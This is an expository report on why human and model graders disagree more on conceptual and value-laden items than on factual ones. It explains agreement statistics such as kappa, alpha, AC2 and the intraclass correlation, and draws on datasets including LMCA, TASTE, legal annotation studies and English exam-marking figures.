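# Why graders disagree most on conceptual and value-laden items, and what that implies for evaluation

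## What graders judge and how their agreement is measured

Developers and researchers evaluate AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A computer can score tasks that have checkable answers, as in arithmetic and much of programming. But many tasks people now give AI systems have no such answer, such as writing a sound philosophical argument, a promising research proposal, or an ethically acceptable reply to someone in distress. Scoring these takes a grader, a person or language model that assigns a label or score to an item. An item is whatever the grader assesses at one time, such as a single reply or a pair of proposals. Developers often use the grades as the standard for measuring other models, so it matters whether two graders give the same item the same grade. They tend to do so less often when the item has no agreed answer.

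Whether a legal reference appears in a court judgment is a factual item. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract legal references from Italian tax-court judgments, and two tax-law experts checked whether 264 of them really appeared in the source text. For a judgment about a snail farmer's VAT refund, the model listed Supreme Court decision 26689/2022 among the authorities. To check that reference, a grader searches the judgment for the number and year, confirms the court, and answers yes or no. Two careful graders should differ on an ordinary citation only if one of them makes a mistake. Some references still required legal judgment, because the experts counted a "legal principle" as invented if it appeared in the text but lawyers would not recognise it as a principle.

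*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument against the view, held by many philosophers, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises appear purely descriptive, but the conclusion is moral. A critic replies that the argument fails because the premise about Bertie and Madeline already contains an "ought". Graders rate the strength of that objection on a scale from 0 to 1.

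The grader has to notice that the premise only reports a belief, and that one can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. The grader then has to decide whether this fully answers the objection. The argument does contain a hidden "ought", as another critique in the same dataset explains, but it is in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Anyone who accepts that premise accepts that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The text doesn't settle whether the critic deserves some credit for suspecting a hidden "ought" but looking for it in the wrong place, so a grader who reads the critic generously can give a higher score without making a mistake.

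Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically find the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, even if the answer is hard to find, because researchers broadly agree on how to find out. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, whether a set of requirements is consistent is a mathematical question, but which requirements a voting rule should meet is a conceptual one. A conceptual item is one that presents the grader with a conceptual question. The condition about progress matters because there would be little sense in scoring arguments if they could not move the question forward.

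Some items are value-laden: the grade depends partly on what the grader thinks is good, fair, harmful or important. One position in the same dataset is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by public-housing quotas and if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for the sake of equality. Two graders can share a correct understanding of both texts and still grade the critique differently because one gives more weight to personal choice. This item is conceptual as well as value-laden. The two properties often occur together, but the puzzle about Aunt Dahlia is conceptual and hardly involves anyone's values, while whether a joke is offensive can depend almost entirely on values.

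### Reliability and validity

A construct is the quality an evaluation is meant to measure, such as argument strength, honesty, or the promise of a research proposal. Graders cannot observe a construct directly. They read a text and assign a number, which the builder of the evaluation hopes will correspond to the construct. Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same items agree. Evaluators can check it by giving the items to several graders, or to the same grader again later (test-retest reliability). Validity is how far the grades measure the construct.

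Reliable grades can be invalid because graders can agree by following the same rule even when that rule has nothing to do with the construct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the example of a grader that compares two answers and always prefers the first. Its test-retest reliability is perfect, but its grades contain no information about quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing whether a grader changes its grade when a small edit alters the construct and keeps its grade when an edit doesn't. Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, so the grade should change if "may improve performance in this basin" becomes "improves performance in all basins", but not if the wording only becomes more formal. They report that most published checks on model graders test only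 whether the grade stays the same when it should.

Graders can also share a wrong rule that is subtler than preferring the first answer. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their dataset, the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by language models are disproportionately weak. Two graders who scored only length and style would agree very well with each other and fairly well with the experts.

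Low reliability means that independent graders give the same item widely different grades. If the item has one right grade, most of them must be missing it. Measures of agreement can't show whether it has one right grade.

### LMCA and TASTE

This section uses two datasets as examples because their makers have published unusually full accounts of the grading. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which contains the items about Aunt Dahlia and the housing quotas, was built by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with the AI company Anthropic. Each item pairs a position, a text that presents a view or argument, with a critique, a text that argues against it. The subjects include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Graders score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions: centrality (how much of the position would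 fail if the claims under attack were false), strength (how far the critique refutes those claims), correctness (how much of what it asserts is true), clarity, dead weight (how much of it contributes nothing to the argument), single issue (whether it keeps to one objection) and an overall score. The team chose to grade critiques because it expects people to agree about arguments more readily than about conclusions. For example, defenders and opponents of utilitarianism can both recognise a serious objection to it, even though nobody can say for certain whether it is the right moral theory. One researcher, Emery Cooper, graded nearly all the critiques, and others independently graded some of them. A short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes to grade. The early version of the dataset held 951 graded critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026)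 describes a release with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in its description of the benchmark that the dataset is not public. Researchers can request access.

*TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals by human researchers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that could have motivated them. After adding some questions of their own and discarding weak ones, they had 45 to use as prompts. One was why defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do well on benchmarks and then fail in use. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each prompt. Ten AI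 safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience graded the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and stated a level of confidence. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and gave them overall scores at least two points apart, and no proposal appears in more than ten pairs. That researcher's preference is the gold label, the single answer that counts as correct when a model takes the test.

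### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same answer. It includes agreement that happens by chance, so two graders who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would still agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement to expect by chance, $p_e$:

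$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To calculate $p_e$, we assume that each grader guesses at random but gives each answer at their usual rate. Suppose that two graders answer 100 yes-or-no items and each says "yes" to half of them. By chance, both would say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items and both would say "no" on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.50. If they agree on 90 items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means they reached 80% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 65 items, kappa is only 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, even though 65% agreement can look respectable in a report.

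The choice between raw agreement and kappa changes published conclusions. Norman and colleagues compared 21 model graders with human labels on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for each grader. A model grader with "85% agreement" had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70 if graders chose each of two answers equally often. The raw figures also exclude every comparison that the human graders called a tie, which probably inflates them. Readers should check whether two agreement figures cover the same items before comparing them.

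Cohen's kappa also applies only when the same two graders rate every item, because it calculates chance agreement from how often each of them gives each rating. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that few current evaluations meet this condition, whether the graders are crowdworkers or a rotating set of models. LMCA and TASTE do not meet it either. Some LMCA critiques have one grader and others have as many as six, and in TASTE the four researchers change from prompt to prompt.

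Krippendorff's alpha copes with all of this. It allows any number of graders, gaps in the data, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between grades drawn at random from the whole dataset. An alpha of 1 means graders never differ on an item. An alpha of 0 means two grades of one item are no closer than two grades of different items. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, any difference counts as 1. For numerical scores, analysts usually use the squared difference, so the gap between grades of 0.20 and 0.70 counts 100 times as much as the gap between 0.60 and 0.65. With two graders and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are almost equal.

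For numerical scores, many researchers instead report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between graders (some are stricter than others) and a remainder that includes noise. If the variance between items is 0.06, that between graders 0.01 and the remainder 0.03, the intraclass correlation is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. Other versions can give different results for the same data. An analyst who cares only about the order of the items may leave out the variance between graders, since a uniformly strict grader doesn't change the order, which gives 0.06 / 0.09, or 0.67. An analyst who will use the average of four graders can divide everything except the variance between items by four, which gives 0.06 / 0.07, or 0.86. To interpret an intraclass correlation, readers therefore need to know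 which version was used and whether it describes one grader or a panel.

The intraclass correlation also depends on the items. The same graders, with the same habits and noise, will get a high value on a mix of very good and very bad critiques and a low one on a set of middling critiques. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case involving KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing. KR-20 was 0.52 for one model grader's verdicts, but the set of responses largely determined that value, and a grader that made no errors would have produced the same one. A reader could easily mistake it for the grader's reliability.

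### When nearly every answer is the same

Kappa and alpha are also sensitive to the mix of items, especially when one answer is far more common than the others. Suppose two graders judge another 100 yes-or-no items. Both say "yes" to 91 and both say "no" to 1. They disagree on the other 8, with each grader saying "yes" to 4 of them. They agree on 92 items, which is more than in the example that gave a kappa of 0.80. But each grader says "yes" 95% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the items. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

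| 100 yes-or-no items | Both "yes" | Split | Both "no" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers balanced, few splits | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answers balanced, many splits | 33 | 35 | 32 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nearly all answers "yes" | 91 | 8 | 1 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 |

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it write the legal assessment. Three senior law students graded 60 of these assessments. Among other things, they recorded whether each assessment included the four steps of the Court's test: whether there was an interference with free expression, and whether that interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.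 The students were divided on only 11 of the resulting 240 yes-or-no items. Raw agreement was 97%, but Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart to Cohen's kappa for more than two graders, was 0.14.

Raina and colleagues attribute the low figure to the prevalence problem, since GPT-5.4 almost never left out a step. That is arithmetically correct, but it does not follow that the 97% can be taken at face value. The published averages imply that the students answered "no" only 13 times in 720. All 13 answers must come from the 11 items on which the students disagreed, because those items account for at least 11 and a single unanimous "no" would add three more, making at least 14. So the three students never all agreed that a step was missing, only that steps were present. The data barely test whether they could agree in recognising a missing step, which is what a user of such grades would most want to know.

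The students also scored how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5, and most of their scores were 4 or 5. Their scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Three model graders agreed with one another more, with an alpha of 0.41, yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). These numbers are weak support for Raina and colleagues' conclusion that the model graders are reliable without being valid, though the conclusion may well be right. When human scores cluster at the top of the scale and barely agree beyond chance, their average is mostly noise, so even an ideal grader's scores could not correlate very highly with it.

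One response is to use a statistic that stays stable when answers are lopsided. The best known is Gwet's AC2, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasons that graders guess only on items they find hard, and that there cannot be many of these when nearly all the answers are alike. In the lopsided example, this lowers expected agreement from 90.5% to 9.5% and raises the coefficient from 0.16 to 0.91. Piccioli and colleagues chose AC2 for its stability. When their two tax experts scored the form of 28 summaries written by the model, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than guessing, while AC2 was 0.98.

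AC2 has a weakness that mirrors kappa's. Two graders who read nothing and say "yes" at random to 95% of the items will agree about 90.5% of the time and get a Gwet coefficient of roughly 0.90, while their kappa would be 0. The tax experts were certainly not guessing, but their average scores imply that they marked down six summaries between them and never the same one. Their AC2 of 0.98 shows that both thought the summaries good, not that they could tell a better summary from a worse one.

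For this reason, no single coefficient can replace the table of answers. In the lopsided example, the graders agree on 91 of the 99 items that at least one of them called "yes", and on 1 of the 9 that at least one of them called "no". Those two fractions are more informative than 0.16 or 0.91, and they are easy to report. If the rare answer is the one that matters, as when graders look for harmful replies, it is better to collect more items for which that answer is likely to be correct.

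Most readers judge whether a reliability figure is good enough by two thresholds from Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised alpha. His textbook *Content Analysis* advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff chose these thresholds by convention and did not derive them from a theory of error. He held that the right standard depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do, which is greater for a medical diagnosis than for an exploratory study. When graders use two answers equally often, an alpha of 0.80 means they disagree on one item in ten, and 0.667 means they disagree on one in six. The thresholds don't apply to other coefficients. The tax experts' scores for form, for example, would fall far below them on kappa and well above them on AC2.

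## How much agreement falls from factual to conceptual and value-laden items

Graders plausibly agree least on conceptual and value-laden items, but this is hard to test by comparing separate studies. If alpha is 0.90 for factual items in one study and 0.40 for ethical items in another, the gap could come from different graders, a different scale or a different mix of items. The most convincing evidence comes from studies in which the same people grade several kinds of item under the same conditions. Three recent studies do this or come close.

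### The same graders on different items

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each student scored every item once on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), in sessions about a week or more apart. The study was mainly meant to find which scale brings model graders' scores closest to people's, but it also shows how well people agree on different tasks. Li and colleagues class two benchmarks as objective-like (sentence similarity and toxicity), two as mixed (moral decisions and truthfulness) and two as subjective (summaries and chatbot answers).

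At first sight there is hardly any drop. On the 0–5 scale, the students' intraclass correlation runs from 0.978 for sentence similarity to 0.881 for truthfulness. These figures describe the average of all 12 students, however, and not a single student. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of a panel of $k$ graders, $r_k$, into that of a single grader, $r_1$:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

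This gives 0.978 / (12 − 11 × 0.978), or 0.79, for sentence similarity and 0.38 for truthfulness. The next table applies the formula to all the published panel figures.

| Benchmark | What the students judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| ToxiGen | How toxic a statement is | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| MoralChoice | How sound a decision in a moral dilemma is | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
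| SummEval | How good a summary of a text is | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| MT-Bench | How good a chatbot's answers are | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA | How truthful an answer is | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Agreement between individuals varies a great deal, but not in the expected order. The students agreed least about truthfulness, on all three scales, although it is the most factual thing on the list. In one item, the question is what is underneath Denver Airport, and the answer is that there are baggage transport tunnels. That is either true or false, but a student who doesn't know can only judge how plausible it sounds. Li and colleagues note that such answers are difficult to score without more context or reference information.

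Students agreed about as much on the moral decisions, by contrast, as on the toxicity ratings, and much more than on the chatbot answers. Part of the reason may be that the instructions told them to consider "generally acceptable ethical principles" and "broadly shared human social values". A student could follow these instructions by estimating what most people think, and two students with different moral views might well give the same estimate. The choice of items matters too. In one scenario, a soldier refuses to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. If most of the sampled decisions were about as easy to judge as many readers will find that one, that alone would raise the intraclass correlation.

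Each row of the table covers only 25 items, so small differences mean little. The figure for summaries rises from 0.53 to 0.68 between the first scale and the last, although the students and the summaries stayed the same. The gap between the top and bottom rows is too large and consistent to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

Six language models also graded the benchmarks, and their agreement with one another fell much further. By the same calculation, a single model's reliability on the 0–5 scale was 0.84 for sentence similarity and 0.79 for moral decisions, but only 0.22 for chatbot answers and 0.18 for summaries.

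A second study lets us compare 14 concepts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts from each study's material. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, each labelled all 1,400 texts for whether the relevant concept was present, without discussing them.

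| Concept | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75% |
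| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking-ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Nakamura and colleagues divide the list at an alpha of 0.4, which puts seven concepts in each half. The upper half averages 0.61 and the lower half 0.28. Both halves mix abstract and concrete concepts. The lowest alpha is for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, on which the three authors agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. But the lower half also includes the enforcement of smoking bans and fund allocation (talk of budgets and sums of money in Indian village assemblies). The upper half includes moral rhetoric, which has a higher alpha than gun control.

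As a rough check, we can separate the seven concepts that name a concrete policy subject (taxes, fiscal policy, finance, gun control, fund allocation, commercial issues and smoking-ban enforcement) from the other seven. The policy subjects have an average alpha of 0.50, and the rest average 0.39. The difference is in the expected direction but fragile, because an adversary's domestic politics could also count as a concrete subject, and moving that one concept narrows the gap to 0.47 versus 0.42.

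Rare labels also distort the order, because they can lower alpha even when raw agreement is high (the prevalence problem). Raw agreement was higher for commercial issues than for fiscal policy (90% against 88%), yet alpha was only half as high. Four of the studies had fewer than 14% positive labels, and all four had an alpha below 0.45 despite raw agreement above 85%. But a rare label doesn't always lower alpha. Judging from the figures, only about 5% of the messages contained negative campaigning, and alpha was still 0.87, presumably because an attack on an opponent is easy to spot.

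A trained team would probably agree more than these numbers suggest. The three authors did no practice rounds and used codebooks they had reconstructed from the published articles with a language model's help. When they rewrote the instructions for the adversary's domestic politics, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They also coded nostalgia in political texts using the original researchers' codebook and reached 0.55, compared with the original coders' 0.56. Only four of the 14 concepts in the table scored higher, even though nostalgia seems like an imprecise concept.

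Training and a careful codebook do not remove the differences, as a study of Czech court decisions shows. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) studied which types of argument judges rely on. Four law students, led by a doctoral student, marked eight types of argument in 272 decisions, with at least two people working independently on each decision. They had practised on more than 60 decisions, and the team had refined the guidelines on more than 200. Koref and colleagues report agreement separately for two parts of the work, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for marking passages of text.

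| Type of argument | Alpha, part I | Alpha, part II | Paragraphs containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case law | 0.95 | 0.94 | 707 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 | 68 |
| History of the law | 0.68 | 0.80 | 58 |
| Legal principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 | 311 |
| Purpose of the law | 0.63 | 0.65 | 315 |
| Wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 | 108 |
| Place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 | 208 |
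| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 | 138 |

Four of the eight types reach Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 in the first part, and three do in the second. The same team read the same decisions with the same training, so the spread in agreement from 0.95 to 0.20 must have a lot to do with the types themselves. The students agreed almost perfectly about arguments from legal scholarship, which were half as common as arguments from practical consequences, so rarity can't explain the spread.

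The two types with the highest agreement are usually easy to spot, because a court that relies on case law cites a case and a court that relies on scholarship cites a commentary. Arguments from the consequences of a ruling have no such marker. Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, extra examples and flowcharts for the three types with the lowest agreement, but the gains were modest, and they concluded that the problem was mainly in the concepts. They found most of the disagreements reasonable, with good arguments for either label.

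The ranking is weaker evidence that values are the problem. The students agreed more on appeals to principles and values than on arguments from the wording of the law, which seem more factual. They also labelled each whole decision as formalistic or not, which required weighing all the arguments together, and reached a kappa of 0.65. That figure is not strictly comparable with the alphas, but it suggests that a broad, abstract label need not produce worse agreement than a narrow one.

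### Recognising values and applying them

A law student can mark a paragraph as an appeal to values without sharing those values or having an opinion about them, and a political scientist can identify moral rhetoric in a party manifesto in the same way. These tasks are about values, but they are not value-laden, because the grade does not depend on what the grader thinks is good or important. Many of the studies that people might cite as evidence about value-laden grading use tasks like these, so they test the claim only indirectly.

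In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students per talk. They first decided whether each sentence was evaluative, then sorted the evaluative ones into Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (evaluations of people's behaviour or character) and Appreciation (evaluations of things). Agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was moderate, with a kappa above 0.50 in four of the eleven subject areas. Agreement on the three classes was much lower.

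When Imamovic and colleagues compared the students with a trained linguist, Judgement had the lowest average agreement. Although Judgement is the ethical class, this is not clear support for the claim, because the students were labelling the speaker's ethics and not their own. Two students with identical moral views could still choose different labels. When a speaker said "it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Appreciation because the speaker was describing a period of time, and the other chose Judgement, perhaps because the weirdness came from what people did.

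The result also may not be stable. Imamovic and colleagues cite Read and Carroll's 2012 study of book reviews, in which graders agreed most on Judgement, with an F-score (a measure of how far two graders' labels overlap, where 1 is perfect) of 0.59, against 0.57 for Appreciation and 0.52 for Affect. In the TED study, each pair of students worked on a different subject area, none was a native speaker of English, and some had trouble with the language. These differences between the students could easily obscure a modest difference in agreement between Judgement, Appreciation and Affect.

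Graders' own values can affect what they see in a text, even when the question is about the text itself. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people rated how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 basic values, such as hedonism and humility. The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that they put the values in the same order and 0 that their orders were unrelated. People's own values helped predict their ratings. Republicans, for instance, were more likely than others to see hedonism, stimulation, humility or care for nature in a given post.

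The distinction between recognising values and applying them is therefore blurred, and it doesn't separate high agreement from low. The 12 students who scored moral decisions were closer to applying values than anyone who labelled social media posts, yet they agreed with each other much more.

### Legal questions and the quality of arguments

Comparisons between separate studies are weaker evidence, but one of them shows what makes grading easy. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that people had sent to a government portal. Two of the researchers graded answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct or incorrect, with a kappa of 0.88. Since they accepted about 72% of the answers, this corresponds to agreement on roughly 95% of them.

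The questions are difficult. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to classify a storey as legally "windowless", which determines what safety equipment the building needs. Answering this requires following a reference from the fire-safety rules to a definition in the building rules. The two graders did not have to work this out because they had the fire agency's official answer and the relevant provisions. Chae and colleagues say that this made reliable grading possible even without specialised legal expertise.

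A kappa of 0.88 thus measures how well two people can tell whether one answer matches another. It does not show that two lawyers would have agreed about the corridor without the official answer. The Denver Airport question is simpler, but the students had nothing to compare the answer with. A difficult question can be fairly easy to grade if a builder can supply an authoritative answer, but no comparable authority exists to settle whether a critique of utilitarianism is strong.

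Argument quality is much closer to a conceptual item, but two well-known datasets on it are poor sources of evidence about agreement. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had made nearly 14,000 comparisons between pairs of these arguments, judging which was more logical, which was more persuasive and which did more to help resolve the disagreement. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would have agreed.

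Ocampo and colleagues report that the best of 12 language models matched the workers' choices with a kappa of 0.49. No model could predict pure noise, so the choices must contain some consistent signal. But we can't tell from this figure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model and how much from the workers.

The other dataset, which *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) uses as its human standard, has grades from three experts for each of 320 arguments on 15 dimensions of quality. Agreement can be calculated from these grades, but the dataset's makers chose the three experts from a group of seven because they had agreed with one another in a pilot study. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it probably understates how much experts in general disagree.

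LMCA and TASTE, the datasets of rated critiques and research proposals, are even closer to the conceptual and value-laden items this report covers. Neither includes plainly factual items scored by the same graders, so they can show how much experts disagree on conceptual material but not how far agreement falls from factual to conceptual items.

### Exam marking

Schools have been grading everything from algebra to essays for much longer, and in England the exams regulator, Ofqual, publishes figures on how consistently examiners do it. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) explains the method. Senior examiners choose some candidates' answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The exam boards then mix these answers into examiners' ordinary work, typically as about 5% of what each examiner marks. The examiner doesn't know which answers they are and can't see the definitive mark.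 Ofqual uses the differences between the examiners' marks and the definitive marks to estimate how likely a candidate is to receive the definitive grade.

Ofqual's later report, *Marking consistency metrics an update*, puts that probability at 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature, with other subjects in between. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, uses Ofqual's chart to give figures of about 0.74 for economics and 0.56 for history.

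In an earlier set of Ofqual figures for individual exam papers, reported in the teachers' magazine Tes in *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*, agreement was about 95% for French, about 85% for physics and just over 50% for English literature. The division is therefore not simply between sciences and humanities. A French exam contains many answers that are either right or wrong, such as verb endings, while an essay on a novel contains few.

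This is some of the best evidence for a real drop, because exam boards already do most of what one would recommend to someone building an evaluation. They give examiners detailed marking instructions and check their work as they mark, yet the gap between subjects remains. The evidence also extends beyond the hidden answers. In a separate Ofqual study, *Marking consistencies*, each marker marked 100 complete scripts, and the spread of their differences from the principal examiner again varied substantially between subjects.

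The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a difference of two marks changes a candidate's grade only if the candidate is near a grade boundary. The probability of a changed grade therefore depends on how many marks separate the grades as well as on how much examiners differ. Most errors are also small. According to another Tes article, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 for every qualification that Ofqual examined. Subjects also differ in the form of their questions as well as in their content, so part of the gap between mathematics and history may be due to the difference between short and long answers.

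Finally, the measure treats any mark that differs from the senior examiners' mark as wrong. *Marking consistency metrics an update* acknowledges that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark, and that allowing for this would make the probabilities somewhat higher. The allowance would presumably matter more for essays than for algebra, in which case part of the published gap comes from the decision to recognise only one right mark.

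### How strong a generalisation survives

No single number can show how far agreement falls, because the studies use different coefficients, different mixes of items, and graders ranging from crowdworkers to trained law students. The difference between the 0.88 for fire-safety answers and the 0.20 for practical consequences therefore does not measure how much agreement falls from factual to conceptual items.

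Agreement also varies widely within a single concept. Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label texts about climate security or fiscal policy, using 20 texts for each concept. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where language models had agreed most, and 60% of the time on the texts where the models had been most divided. An evaluation that uses fiscal policy texts could therefore show high or low agreement depending on which texts its builder chose.

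Agreement is usually high when graders can settle an item by pointing to something, such as a citation, an official answer or a rule of grammar, and it is usually lower and much less predictable when they can't. The grading-scale study, the Czech decisions and the exam figures support this well. Conceptual items nearly always belong to the second group, because by definition nothing available to the grader settles them. Value-laden items often do too, but graders rarely disagree about an obvious cruelty. Conceptual and value-laden items therefore don't always have the lowest agreement. Students agreed more about moral decisions than about the truth of answers they couldn't check, and doctoral students agreed more about moral rhetoric than about the enforcement of smoking bans.

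## Finding out why graders disagree

A low agreement figure doesn't show what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. If two graders differ because one skipped a paragraph, the evaluation needs an attention check. If they differ because the instructions are vague, the instructions need rewriting. If they understand everything and still differ because they care about different things, neither remedy will help. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) call these three situations operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They point out that a majority vote treats all three alike.

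To find out which causes matter, a builder can have the same graders grade a sample again, collect their reasons, and sort those reasons by cause. The builder can also test whether grades differ systematically between groups of graders.

### Grading the same items twice

Regrading shows how much of the disagreement is mere inconsistency. For yes-or-no items the arithmetic is exact. Suppose that one grader would answer "yes" to an item with probability $p_a$ and another with probability $p_b$, and that each answer is independent of the others. The probability that the two graders disagree is

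$$p_a(1-p_b) + p_b(1-p_a) = \big[\,p_a(1-p_a) + p_b(1-p_b)\,\big] + (p_a - p_b)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average rate at which the two graders change their own answers, and the squared term comes from a lasting difference between them. If graders change their own answers on 15% of items and disagree with each other on 40%, inconsistency accounts for 15 percentage points of their disagreement and lasting differences for the other 25. If both rates are 40%, there is no sign of a lasting difference.

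Graders who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are, so it helps to wait before retesting them and to change the order of the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both with graders who compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses swapped, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The correlation between different graders was 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the score changes, but the graders apparently had steady and somewhat different ideas of what counts as a similar meaning.

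In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two graders rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, higher than either grader's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Much of their original disagreement therefore did not reflect a lasting difference between them. However, the researchers had picked the texts by how far apart the first scores were, and very large gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. A builder can avoid this problem by regrading a random sample, not just the worst disagreements.

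People can also be inconsistent in their moral judgments. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, with six of the comparisons appearing twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study by several of the same researchers, found a rate of around 10–18% for controversial cases over ten sessions in two weeks.

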